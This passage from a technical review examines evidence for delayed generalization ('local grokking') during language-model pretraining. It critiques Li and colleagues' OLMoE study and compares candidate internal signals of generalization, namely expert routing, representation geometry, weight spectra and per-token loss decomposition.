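To pair training groups with test groups, Li and colleagues used a small language model that turns texts on similar subjects into similar lists of numbers. Within each area, they averaged the similarity between the texts in each training group and those in each test group. The Hungarian algorithm then found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which does not always give a group its closest match. If training group A has a similarity of 0.62 to test group X and 0.60 to Y, while B has 0.61 to X and 0.50 to Y, the algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X, because 0.60 + 0.61 is more than 0.62 + 0.50.

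### What the ten checkpoints showed

In every area, the loss on different samples settled at different times throughout the run. Benchmark scores were unstable early on and began to rise steadily only after the loss on many samples had settled. However, an earlier version of the paper, *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), describes cases in which accuracy rose early and then declined before the loss on many samples had settled.

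The model had memorized many more samples when its math and code scores began to rise steadily than when its commonsense and chemistry scores did. However, the researchers adjusted $\varepsilon$ so that every area ended with about the same share of memorized samples, so the count at any moment largely reflects how far the run has progressed. The finding may mean little more than that math and code scores rose later, and it doesn't necessarily show that they require more memorized text.

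The strongest evidence for local grokking comes from four matched pairs of groups in math. The first three columns of the table give the study's results. The last two give estimates based on the checkpoint spacing and on the training settings that Muennighoff and colleagues published.

| Loss settled by step | Test items correct from step | Reported delay (steps) | Range the checkpoints allow | Delay converted to steps at the peak learning rate |
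|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 | 0 to 125,000 | 119,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 | 245,000 to 485,000 | 310,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 | 245,000 to 490,000 | 272,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 | 365,000 to 610,000 | 260,000 |

The reported delays range from about half a trillion to two trillion tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that the delay grows with the difficulty of the data, because the groups whose loss settled later also took longer to generalize.

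The model was consistently correct on all four test groups by step 855,000, before it started its second pass through the corpus. The delays therefore occurred without the model training on the whole corpus again, whereas the small networks trained on their equations thousands of times. Passages that occur more than once in the corpus could still have contributed.

### Memorized samples that the model had mostly not read

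The study's loss thresholds are far too loose to show that the model could recite a memorized sample. To check whether their choice of $\varepsilon$ mattered, Li and colleagues tried values from 1.5 to 2.0 nats (perplexities of about 4.5 to 7.4) on the chemistry samples. If the model generated text according to its own probabilities, it would reproduce a 50-token passage with an average loss of 1.5 nats with probability $e^{-75}$, or less than one in $10^{32}$. Some memorized samples will have a much lower loss than the threshold, but the definition does not require it.

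The model had often not yet trained on a sample when its loss on that sample settled. Muennighoff and colleagues shuffled the corpus before each pass, so the chance that the model had trained on a randomly chosen sample by a given step equals the share of the corpus it had covered. That share was 0.5% at step 5,000, 13% at step 125,000, 25% at step 245,000 and 38% at step 370,000. Training on a sample once may have helped its loss to settle, in which case the memorized groups contain more samples the model had trained on than these percentages imply. Even so, nearly all of the samples in the first group must have been new to the model, unless it had already trained on copies of them elsewhere in the corpus.

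For that first group, the 120,000 steps of delay therefore separate one kind of generalization, predicting unread math pages, from another, solving math problems.

The commonsense samples may not have been training text. Li and colleagues state that they drew all their training samples from OLMoE's corpus, and they took the commonsense ones from the books in Dolma. But Muennighoff and colleagues list no books in the corpus apart from Wikibooks, and they used book text from Dolma to measure held-out loss. If the model never trained on these books, the commonsense samples described as "memorized" are all held-out text.

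A settled loss also leaves plenty of room for learning. The rule allows the loss on a sample to differ from its final value by 0.05 nats per token. On a page of 1,000 tokens, this adds up to 50 nats, enough for more than 20 tokens to go from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9. On a page of worked solutions, those could be the tokens that give the results of the calculations, so the model might improve at the steps the test requires while the page still counts as settled.

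The memorized samples also don't represent the rest of the corpus. By design, 75 to 80% of the samples did not qualify as memorized before the last checkpoint, because their loss was too high or still changing. The model may have learned to solve the test problems from these samples. Benchmark scores could therefore have risen after the loss settled on the most predictable quarter of the samples because the model was still making ordinary progress on the other three quarters.

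The checks on the thresholds do not address these problems. Li and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ between 1.5 and 2.0, and $\delta$ between 0.03 and 0.05, and found that a trend in the model's routing measures for chemistry did not change. They do not report how the same changes affect the delays in math.

### Does the delay grow with difficulty?

In the charts of the four math pairs, a flat loss curve precedes a sharp rise in accuracy. Much of this shape follows from how the researchers formed the groups. Each training group contains only samples whose loss stopped changing by a certain checkpoint, and each test group contains only items that the model answers correctly from a certain checkpoint on. Accuracy in a test group therefore has to jump at that checkpoint, and the jump ends near 100% because the group excludes items that the model never solved reliably. *Not All Explanations for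 Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues more generally that grokking's striking appearance often depends on the choice of metric, and that ordinary loss charts look less remarkable. Here, the model's probability for the right answer could have risen slowly for most of the run before it was high enough for the item to count as solved.

The evidence for a link between training groups and test groups depends on how they are matched, because the grouping does not determine which goes with which. Random matching would sometimes produce the same pattern. If test groups can form at any of the ten checkpoints, there are 5,040 ways to pair four early training groups with them. All four delays are positive in 1,296 of these, about a quarter. In 126, or one in 40, the delays, counted in checkpoints, also never get shorter from one pair to the next, as in the study. Chance is therefore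 an unlikely explanation for the full pattern, but the study shows matched pairs for only one of its four areas. If the researchers had been free to choose the clearest area, the odds would be closer to one in ten.

A match between texts is also weak evidence that learning one led to learning the other. The method compares the average subject and wording of whole groups of texts, and all the groups in a comparison are about math. Advanced notation may make pages hard to predict and problems hard to solve. If so, the method would pair groups of pages learned late with groups of problems learned late, even if the model had learned to solve those problems from different pages.

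With so few checkpoints, the size of the delays is uncertain too. A training group labeled 125,000 may have settled at any time after step 5,000, and a test group labeled 490,000 may have become reliable at any time after step 370,000, so the true delay for that pair could be anywhere from 245,000 to 485,000 steps. The first pair clearly has a shorter delay than the other three, but the ranges for those three overlap. The reported delays of the second and third pairs, 365,000 and 370,000 steps, are both three checkpoints long and differ only because the checkpoints are slightly unevenly spaced. OLMoE has more than 200 public checkpoints, so the delays could be measured more precisely, but each additional checkpoint would need its own instruction tuning and tests.

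The falling learning rate could also explain the trend. Muennighoff and colleagues lowered it from 0.0004 to 0.00004 along a cosine curve, so a late step changed the weights much less than an early one. In the small networks of Truong, Truong and colleagues, the delay varied inversely with the learning rate. If the same holds here, each step should count in proportion to its learning rate, as in the last column of the table. With this weighting, the first delay is still the shortest, but the other three shrink from 310,000 to 272,000 to 260,000. The adjustment is rough, since nobody has shown that a large model's progress on math problems is proportional to the learning rate. But it does show that a longer delay in steps does not necessarily mean the data is harder.

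Li and colleagues infer a sample's difficulty only from how late its loss settled. They report that the delay grows with difficulty, but strictly they have shown only that it grows with the time of settling. Text can also settle late because its subject is rare in the corpus, or because its loss drifts slowly until the learning rate is low. Difficulty ratings that do not depend on the model, such as the school year in which students meet a topic, would allow a real test.

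The reported trend toward longer delays in later groups is more credible because one possible bias works against it. The run ends at the same step for every group, so groups that settle later have less time to show a delay. A group whose loss settled at step 370,000 can have a delay of up to 730,000 steps, while one that settled at step 980,000 can have a delay of only 120,000. If the delays were random, this limit would tend to make them shorter for later groups. But it also means that the trend cannot be checked much further, because no group that settled at step 615,000 or later could show a delay of more than 485,000 steps, the longest in the table.

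### Instruction tuning and the lack of a held-out comparison

Muckatira and colleagues raise two objections to the study. The first is that Li and colleagues tested the model only after instruction tuning, so it is unclear whether the changes they saw came from pretraining alone.

Muennighoff and colleagues' own results show how much tuning can matter. The finished OLMoE model solved 3.0% of the problems in GSM8k, a set of school math problems, before instruction tuning and 40.5% after it. They think the likely cause is the extra math data in their tuning set. Their tuning was much more extensive than Li and colleagues' and changed all of the weights, but both included MetaMathQA. The score on MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, rose only from 49.8% to 51.4%.

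However, every checkpoint received the same tuning, so the later ones must have done better because of pretraining. Pretraining may have taught them to solve the problems, or it may have made them better at learning to solve problems from a short course of examples. In the second case, the delay measures when the model became easy to teach. Testing the checkpoints without tuning would not settle which explanation is right for math, because the untuned model solves only 3% of the problems at the end of pretraining, which leaves almost nothing to measure at earlier checkpoints.

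The filter for leaked test items does not answer this objection, because it is meant to find test items that appear in the pretraining data. The paper describes no similar check for overlap between the tuning problems and the test problems. The filter's fixed cutoff could also let some leaked items through. If the model was trained on a web page containing a test question late in the run, it might answer that question correctly from then on, which would look like delayed generalization.

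Li and colleagues checked one aspect of the tuning by doubling the LoRA rank from 32 to 64. The relation between their routing measures and the test scores stayed nearly the same. This partly answers the objection, since it suggests that the exact size of the added matrices is not important. But the check covered only commonsense questions, and it did not compare tuned with untuned checkpoints or measure the delays again.

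A test's format can also cause a lag. During OLMoE's pretraining, Muennighoff and colleagues tracked a version of MMLU in which the model must give the letter of the right answer. The score began to rise only after about one trillion tokens, around step 240,000, which they attribute to the model learning the multiple-choice format late. Before it learns the format, a model may know the chemistry a question tests but be unable to choose the right letter. CommonsenseQA and the chemistry test are also multiple-choice, so learning the format late could explain some of the lag in those two areas, unless the model had already learned it from instruction tuning. This is less likely to explain the lag in math and code, where the model must write out a solution.

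Muckatira and colleagues also object that the study defines grokking by training loss alone, without a validation split. Li and colleagues made this choice because held-out loss does not measure success at tasks, and some tasks have no single reference answer. They collected separate validation texts for each area, but only to compare the loss on them with benchmark scores across checkpoints.

The objection still matters because, without a held-out comparison, the study cannot show that the model went through a memorization phase. The comparison would need texts similar to each training group that were never in the corpus. If the loss on those texts settled at the same time as the loss on the training group, the model would have learned to predict that kind of text in general, and there would be no memorization for later generalization to replace. If the loss on the training group settled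 clearly earlier, the result would resemble classical grokking much more closely. The high share of samples the model had not yet trained on makes the first outcome more likely for the groups whose loss settled early. Since OLMoE's data and training code are public, researchers could try to reconstruct which samples the model had trained on by each checkpoint and compare them with the ones it had not.

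### Evidence from other models

Li and colleagues also trained nanoMoE, a much smaller mixture-of-experts model with 55 million parameters, on about 25 billion tokens of web text for 50,000 steps. They saved ten checkpoints and used a larger language model to select 7,857 samples related to commonsense reasoning. They then tested every checkpoint on four commonsense benchmarks without instruction tuning.

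After nanoMoE's loss on groups of samples had settled, its routing kept changing in the same direction as in OLMoE, and the routing measures again tracked the test scores. This result is stronger evidence against the first objection than the change in LoRA rank, because it involved no tuning. However, it does not reproduce the delay, because the researchers report no matched training and test groups for nanoMoE and therefore no delays to compare with those in math.

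Liang and Li (2025) also use the term "local grokking" in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, a study of how to make models forget specific data. They apply it to Phi-1.5, a small language model that they fine-tuned on profiles of invented authors. They identified the effect from the loss and acknowledge that this may not capture every aspect of generalization. Because they fine-tuned an already pretrained model on a small synthetic dataset, their experiment does not test whether generalization is delayed when a model is trained in a single pass over a large corpus.

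No published study appears to have repeated the matched-group analysis on a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Li and colleagues needed a mixture of experts to study routing, but measuring the delay requires only the loss on training samples and the answers to test items at a series of checkpoints. Openly developed dense models such as OLMo, from the same institute as OLMoE, would be suitable.

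## Expert routing and other internal signals as monitors of generalization

If benchmark scores can rise while the loss on related text stays flat, something inside the model must still be changing. Li and colleagues looked for this change in OLMoE's routing, which is how the model distributes each text among its experts. They propose two measures of routing as monitors of generalization, because developers can compute both from training text without instruction tuning or benchmark tests. Other researchers have looked for signals that don't require experts in the internal representations of dense models, in the weights, and in the loss on individual tokens.

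A useful monitor should give developers information about accuracy that they could not get from the number of training steps alone, ideally before accuracy changes. A correlation with accuracy in a finished run is not enough to show that a signal does this.

### How a router's choices become a pathway

The router in each layer of OLMoE is a small linear projection followed by a softmax, as *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) explains. The projection is a matrix $W_\ell$ with one row for each expert. Multiplying it by a token's internal representation $x$, a list of numbers, gives 64 scores. The softmax turns these into positive routing weights $g_1, \dots, g_{64}$ that add up to 1. The eight experts with the largest weights process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs $E_k(x)$:

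$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{top 8}} g_k(x)\, E_k(x), \qquad g(x) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_\ell x)$$

During pretraining, Muennighoff and colleagues also added a small penalty for uneven use of the experts.

Each token in a text takes its own route through the model, so Li and colleagues average the routing weights over all the tokens in each layer to get one pathway per text. They rank the experts in each layer by average weight and keep the top ones until their combined weight passes 0.7. They then write the pathway as a string of expert numbers, with commas between experts in the same layer and hyphens between layers. In a model with two layers, the pathway "3,1,5-9,1" would mean that a text mainly used experts 3, 1 and 5 in the first layer, then experts 9 and 1 in the second.

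Pathway distance is the edit distance between two pathway strings, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Suppose one text has the pathway "3,1,5-9,1" and a second has "3,5-9,2". If each expert number counts as one unit, the distance is 2, because expert 1 is deleted from the first layer and replaced with expert 2 in the second layer. Order also matters, so a text with the pathway "1,3,5-9,1" is also at distance 2 from the first text, even though it uses the same experts, because the top two experts in the first layer have swapped places. If the comparison runs character by character, replacing expert 12 with expert 13 counts as one edit and replacing it with expert 45 counts as two, although the numbers are only labels.

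Li and colleagues average this distance over pairs of samples. A smaller average means that the texts share more of their routes.

Their second measure, pathway consistency, compares neighboring layers for a single text. Each row of a router's matrix acts as an embedding of one expert. For text $i$ and layer $\ell$, the weighted average of these rows is a vector $e_{i,\ell}$ that summarizes where the text went. With $L$ layers, the paper defines consistency as

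$$C_i = 1 - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \frac{\cos(e_{i,\ell},\, e_{i,\ell+1})}{\max_{\ell}\cos(e_{i,\ell},\, e_{i,\ell+1}) + \epsilon}$$

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Comparing vectors from different routers makes sense only if neighboring layers represent text in similar ways. Li and colleagues assume this because earlier work found strong correlations between adjacent layers.

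A model with four layers has three cosines. If they are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, each ratio is 1 and $C_i$ is 0. If they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the ratios are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and $C_i$ is 0.5. Despite its name, the measure as printed is higher when routing is more erratic, as the paper notes below the formula. Because each cosine is divided by the largest one, cosines of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 also give a $C_i$ of 0, so a text whose route changes almost completely at every layer gets the same score as one whose route barely changes.

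### How routing changed during the run

Early in OLMoE's pretraining, most texts took nearly the same route through the experts, so the average distance between routes was small. The distance rose while the model was memorizing the samples, as defined by the loss threshold, and fell after their loss had settled. Li and colleagues interpret the fall as a shift toward computations that similar texts can share.

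A small distance can therefore occur both before the model has learned to treat texts differently and after it has supposedly learned what they have in common, so a developer could not tell from a single measurement which stage the model had reached. The paper is also inconsistent about the early stage, since it elsewhere describes the first pathways as random and specific to each text.

In the group whose loss settled by step 245,000, the distance fell most steeply in the early layers, fell less steeply in the deeper ones, and rose in the last layer. Li and colleagues suggest that early layers settle on general-purpose representations while deeper ones stay flexible.

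They also measured how much the changes in each type of weight slowed over the run. The routers slowed the most, with a score of 0.151, compared with 0.083 for the attention layers and 0.063 for the experts. So much of the later learning may have happened inside the experts, where pathway measures cannot detect it directly. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) similarly argues that a stable choice of experts need not mean that the neurons within them are stable. It therefore tracks the importance of individual neurons through the training of OLMoE and another mixture of experts, OpenMoE.

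Li and colleagues ran two checks for simpler explanations of the falling distance. One possibility is that the penalty for uneven expert use pushed the pathways of all texts closer together. To test this, they measured the distance between math and code samples at the same checkpoints. That distance fluctuated irregularly with no downward trend, which is good evidence against a change that affects all text equally.

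The second check concerns the length of the strings. If a few experts carry most of the routing weight, fewer are needed to pass the 0.7 threshold, so the strings get shorter and there is less to edit. Routing entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread. Its correlation with distance was only 0.24 across 141,530 pairs of samples, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in distance. However, the researchers pooled pairs from different checkpoints and mixed same-subject pairs with math-code pairs. Large differences between subjects could hide a stronger link within one subject over time.

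Li and colleagues computed OLMoE's pathway measures only on memorized samples, so they did not test whether the distance between pathways also fell for texts on the same subject whose loss was still changing. If it did, the decline would reflect growing specialization by subject and not memorization in particular.

### The correlations with test accuracy

The main evidence for using routing as a monitor is the correlations in the table below. The first number in each cell is Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. The number in parentheses is Spearman's, which compares only their order. Distance and loss should both fall as accuracy rises, so if either is a good monitor, its correlation should be near −1.

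| Measure | Math | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 (−0.9487) | −0.93 (−0.9276) | −0.98 (−0.9747) | −0.93 (−0.9487) |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 (0.9487) | 0.98 (0.9856) | 0.98 (0.9747) | 0.99 (0.9487) |
| Training loss | −0.04 (−0.2108) | −0.07 (−0.2052) | 0.64 (0.4104) | 0.79 (0.9487) |
| Training loss, moving average | 0.47 (0.3162) | 0.25 (−0.2052) | 0.79 (0.6669) | 0.87 (0.9487) |
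| Validation loss | 0.48 (−0.1054) | 0.55 (0.8721) | −0.58 (−0.4617) | −0.33 (−0.3162) |

The routing measures look far better than any version of the loss. But the sign of the consistency correlations does not match the printed formula, so one of the two must be wrong. If a higher $C_i$ means more erratic routing, a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 would mean that routing became more erratic as accuracy rose, the opposite of what Li and colleagues conclude. The most likely explanation is that they left out the "1 −" when they computed the table, which would reverse the sign of the correlations without changing their size.

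### How many checkpoints the table rests on

The Spearman values make it possible to work out roughly how many checkpoints went into each column. With $n$ checkpoints and no ties, the ranks run from 1 to $n$, and their squared deviations from the mean add up to $S = n(n^2-1)/12$. If two checkpoints tie, each gets the average of their two ranks, which lowers the sum by 1/2. When the two orders agree perfectly apart from one such tie, Spearman's correlation is

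$$\rho = \frac{S - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{S\,(S - \tfrac{1}{2})}} = \sqrt{\frac{S - \tfrac{1}{2}}{S}}$$

| Checkpoints | $S$ | Correlation with one tie |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | √(4.5/5) = 0.9487 |
| 5 | 10 | √(9.5/10) = 0.9747 |
| 6 | 17.5 | √(17/17.5) = 0.9856 |
| 10 | 82.5 | √(82/82.5) = 0.9970 |

The first three values are the ones that recur in Li and colleagues' results. The value for math and chemistry, 0.9487, would also fit five checkpoints with two ties, since √(9/10) rounds to 0.9487. Each area's correlations therefore appear to rest on four to six checkpoints rather than all ten. For code, the loss values of 0.2052 and 0.8721 fit five checkpoints but not six, so that column may compare routing and loss over different stretches of the run.

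Such small samples make high correlations easy to get. Four checkpoints can be ordered in 24 ways, and two of those orders give a correlation of 0.9487 in the expected direction, so chance alone would produce it one time in 12. With six checkpoints, chance would produce 0.9856 one time in 360. The weak correlations for loss are no more reliable than the strong ones for routing. When Li and colleagues repeated the commonsense instruction tuning with a larger LoRA rank, the Spearman correlation for the smoothed training loss dropped from 0.67 to 0.21. The pretraining checkpoints were the same, so the change should have come from the accuracy scores alone.

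The replication on nanoMoE, the researchers' much smaller model, has the same problem. Across its four benchmarks, the Spearman correlations for the routing measures are 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 in absolute value. Without ties, values of 0.8 and 0.9 are possible with five checkpoints but not with ten, and the paper describes an evaluation of all ten. It also reports a Pearson correlation of −1.0000 between distance and accuracy on ARC-Challenge. Real test scores rarely lie as close to a straight line as that would require.

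### Step count as the missing baseline

The table covers so few checkpoints because Li and colleagues used only those after accuracy in an area had begun its sustained rise, to exclude the period when scores were close to random. But accuracy rises across checkpoints selected this way, so anything else that steadily rises or falls over them will correlate strongly with it.

The simplest baseline for comparison is the number of training steps. In a hypothetical run with accuracy of 30%, 38%, 42% and 42% at four evenly spaced checkpoints, the step count has a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with accuracy and a Spearman correlation of 0.9487, about the same as the routing measures have for math. The paper does not include this baseline, so its correlations show that routing and accuracy both changed steadily late in the run, but not that routing provides any information about accuracy beyond what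 the step count provides.

We have good reason to expect routing to change steadily. Muennighoff and colleagues measured router saturation, the share of a checkpoint's expert choices that match those at the end of training. In OLMoE, it had reached up to about 80% after 40% of pretraining. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports a similar trend in other mixture-of-experts models, where saturation rose sharply within the first few thousand steps and then more slowly, passing 70% in most layers by the midpoint. Saturation ends at 100% by definition, whatever the model can do by then, so it would probably also correlate well with accuracy over the last few checkpoints of a successful run.

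A fairer test would be to check whether unusually large changes in routing between two checkpoints coincide with unusually large gains in accuracy. An even better test would be to fit the relationship between routing and accuracy on one run and use it to predict accuracy in another. Li and colleagues did neither, and four to six checkpoints would be too few for the first test.

The comparison with validation loss is also less informative than it looks, because the validation texts do not come from the training corpus. The validation set for code consists of LeetCode programming exercises, and the other areas use competition mathematics problems, commonsense question sets and chemistry reference texts. A model's loss on such texts depends heavily on how familiar the format is. The table therefore does not show how well loss on held-out OpenWebMath pages, for example, would have tracked math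 accuracy.

A developer also could not use the monitor during a run in the form that Li and colleagues tested. The rule for selecting memorized samples depends on their final loss, which nobody knows until training ends. Choosing when to start the comparison also required the benchmark scores that the monitor is meant to replace. Both problems may have solutions, such as using a fixed set of texts from each subject, but the researchers did not try them.

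Routing may change before accuracy improves. If the four to six checkpoints are the last ones of the run, accuracy began its sustained rise between steps 490,000 and 735,000. The distances in the paper's charts were falling well before that, after steps 125,000 and 245,000. But the charts use the same two starting points for all four subjects, so they do not show that an earlier fall in distance goes with an earlier rise in accuracy.

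### What the generalization bound proves

Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why simpler routing should help. It concerns a model with one mixture-of-experts layer that learns from $n$ examples with noisy numerical answers. The argument starts from a measure of how similar two inputs are to the model:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_{k} g_k(x_i)\, g_k(x_j)\, K_k(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $g_k(x_i)$ is the weight the router gives expert $k$ for input $x_i$. The kernel $K_k(x_i, x_j)$ measures how much a small training update on $x_j$ would change that expert's output on $x_i$. Two inputs count as similar if the router sends them to the same experts and those experts process them similarly.

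The theorem limits the model's error on new inputs, beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. With probability at least $1-q$,

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{C_1\lambda^2}{n}\, y^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-2}\, y \;+\; \frac{C_2\,\sigma^2}{n}\left(d_{\text{eff}} + \log\frac{1}{q}\right), \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(H(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\right)$$

The vector $y$ contains the training answers, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $\lambda$ is the regularization strength, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The important quantity is the effective dimension, $d_{\text{eff}}$, which is roughly the number of independent patterns the model can fit. Each eigenvalue $\mu$ of $H$ adds $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$ to it, which is close to 1 when $\mu$ is much larger than $\lambda$ and close to 0 when it is much smaller.

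Suppose there are four inputs and $\lambda = 1$. If each input goes to its own expert and every diagonal entry of $H$ is 10, $H$ has four eigenvalues of 10, and the effective dimension is 4 × 10/11, or about 3.6. If all four go to the same expert and it treats them alike, every entry of $H$ is 10. $H$ then has one eigenvalue of 40 and three of 0, and the effective dimension is 40/41, just under 1. With fewer independent patterns to fit, the model has less room to fit the noise, which lowers the second term of the bound.

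Sharing experts also affects the first term and can increase it. In the same example, suppose the correct answers are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The factor $y^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-2}y$ is about 0.03 with separate experts but 4 with a shared one, because a model that treats all four inputs alike cannot give them different answers. If all four answers are 1, sharing lowers the factor to about 0.002. Shared pathways therefore help when the inputs have similar correct answers, but a smaller pathway distance does not guarantee a smaller bound.

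The theorem also assumes that the router stays frozen while the experts train, so it can compare fixed routing patterns but does not cover a pattern that changes during training. It does not show that pretraining makes routing simpler, or that a change in routing causes a jump in accuracy. Because it covers only one layer, it also does not apply to pathway consistency, which compares consecutive layers.

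The theorem also assumes that the experts' weights stay close to their initial values, as in the lazy regime. If Kumar and colleagues' account of grokking is right, this assumption rules out the process the theorem is meant to help explain.

Li and colleagues tested the link between pathway distance and effective dimension on a small model with 16 experts and artificial data. They trained it repeatedly, each time with a different frozen random router, and found that runs with larger distances had larger effective dimensions. This supports using distance as a stand-in for effective dimension in that setting, but they did not measure the effective dimension of OLMoE during pretraining.

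### The geometry of internal representations

Most openly developed models with published checkpoints are dense, so they have no router to monitor. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) examined the representations of two dense model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and recorded the last layer's vector for each passage's final token. They then measured how many directions these vectors spread out in.

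Their main measure, RankMe, starts from the share $p_i$ of the total variance that lies along each principal direction:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

If four directions each hold a quarter of the variance, RankMe is 4. If one holds 97% and the other three hold 1% each, it is about 1.2. α-ReQ measures how quickly the variance declines from the largest direction to the smaller ones, and it usually falls when RankMe rises.

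The loss fell almost without interruption, while RankMe changed direction twice. It dropped during the first steps, while the learning rate was still increasing and the models produced repetitive text. It then rose two- to threefold in what the researchers call the entropy-seeking phase, and fell again in the compression-seeking phase. The same sequence appeared in models of every size they studied.

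To find out what the models were learning in each phase, the researchers compared Pythia's predictions with simple statistics of its training corpus. For each token, they looked up the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the corpus and checked which tokens followed it there. About 72% of these runs were no longer than four tokens, so the comparison mainly captures short, familiar phrases. These statistics matched Pythia's probabilities most closely late in the entropy-seeking phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, then rose sharply, mostly in the compression-seeking phase. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases.

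This is one of the closest parallels to grokking in ordinary pretraining, and the researchers write that accuracy on TriviaQA "groks". But the model first learned to match the statistics of short phrases, not to predict its training examples perfectly, and the loss was still falling when the scores rose.

The researchers also found that two conditions were enough to produce the expansion and later compression in a simplified linear model: some tokens are much more frequent than others, and the representation has fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. The model learns frequent tokens first, then fits in the rare ones by reusing already dominant directions. If the same happens in language models, the late gain on TriviaQA might simply reflect that rarer words and facts take longer to learn.

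RankMe has the same ambiguity as pathway distance when used as a monitor. SciQ accuracy improved first as RankMe rose and then as it fell, so the same RankMe value can correspond to different levels of ability. Across the models, SciQ accuracy had correlations of −0.62 to −0.89 with RankMe and 0.54 to 0.84 with α-ReQ. These are weaker than the routing correlations but cover more models. Again, there is no comparison with step count.

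Removing the ten directions with the most variance from the fully trained Pythia-1B's representations barely changed its SciQ accuracy, which went from 83.8% to 84.9%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5%, about chance for four options. For this test, then, the model hardly needs the directions in which variance concentrates during compression. This raises a further question about what the measure captures. Li, Agrawal and colleagues take the result as a reason to measure all directions together, and they acknowledge that their findings are mainly correlational.

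They did not use the geometry to forecast a score. The phases are also harder to recognize during a run than afterward. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression later in training, so a developer who saw RankMe begin to fall could not be sure that the main compression phase had started.

### Patterns in the weights

A signal that depends only on the weights would be even more convenient, since it needs no text. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, tested one on a three-layer network that learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images. They multiplied the initial weights by eight, which delays generalization, and trained without weight decay for 10 million steps, or about 2 million passes through the images. Accuracy on new images rose after about 100,000 steps and peaked around 1 million. It then fell to about 50%, a late collapse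 they call anti-grokking, while accuracy on the training images stayed perfect.

Their measure describes the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the matrix $W^\top W/N$, where $W$ contains a layer's weights and $N$ is its number of rows. In trained networks, the number of very large eigenvalues often falls off roughly as a power law, $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. According to the theory Prakash and Martin use, an $\alpha$ above 5 or 6 means that a layer still looks nearly random, 2 is ideal, and a value below 2 indicates overfitting.

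| Layer | After fitting the training images (100,000 steps) | At peak test accuracy (1 million steps) | After the collapse (10 million steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The network has perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy both before it generalizes and after the collapse, but the exponent distinguishes the two states. None of the four other progress measures that Prakash and Martin tried, including the total size of the weights, reliably detected the collapse.

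It is much less clear whether the exponent gives advance warning. The 2025 paper calls it an early warning and describes the drop below 2 as preceding and coinciding with the fall in accuracy. But *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), an extended version of that paper, places the drop just after the fall in accuracy and treats the exponent as a secondary signal. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, the exponent rose during the collapse, to about 3.1 in one layer, so a fixed threshold of 2 cannot serve as a general alarm.

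The extended version relies mainly on what the researchers call correlation traps. To find them, they randomly shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which should destroy any structure, and look for eigenvalues much larger than those of a random matrix. Such outliers indicate that a few individual weights have become extremely large. Many traps appeared in both networks around the start of the collapse.

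However, the evidence that traps appear before accuracy declines is inconsistent. The 2025 paper lists one trap in each layer at peak accuracy, while the 2026 version lists none for what appears to be the same experiment. Traps also appeared in training with a little weight decay, where accuracy declined only slightly, so their presence alone does not show how much accuracy will decline.

Prakash and Martin also examined two language models published by OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and found an unusual number of layers with an exponent below 2. They suggested that this may harm performance in unpredictable ways but did not test whether it does. Since they analyzed only the finished models, their result does not show when either model learned anything.

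### Splitting the loss by token and direction

The loss may contain information that averaging removes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that splits the loss by token and by the direction in which training moved the weights. Unlike Nanda and colleagues' progress measures, POLCA does not require knowing in advance what to look for.

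For a token $x$ and a direction $b$ in the space of all weights, the main part of the calculation is

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is how steeply the token's loss changes along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$ between two checkpoints. The full method adds a correction for curvature. If a token's loss falls by 0.02 nats between two checkpoints, it could have dropped by 0.30 along one direction and risen by 0.28 along others, but the total loss doesn't show these separate changes. POLCA groups tokens whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

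Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Its average loss leveled off after about 1,000 steps. Of the groups that POLCA found, 35.5% had their sharpest change after that point, compared with none of the groups based on the ordinary loss of each token. In one POLCA group, 97% of the digits required carrying a 1. Grouping by ordinary loss never produced a share above 52%.

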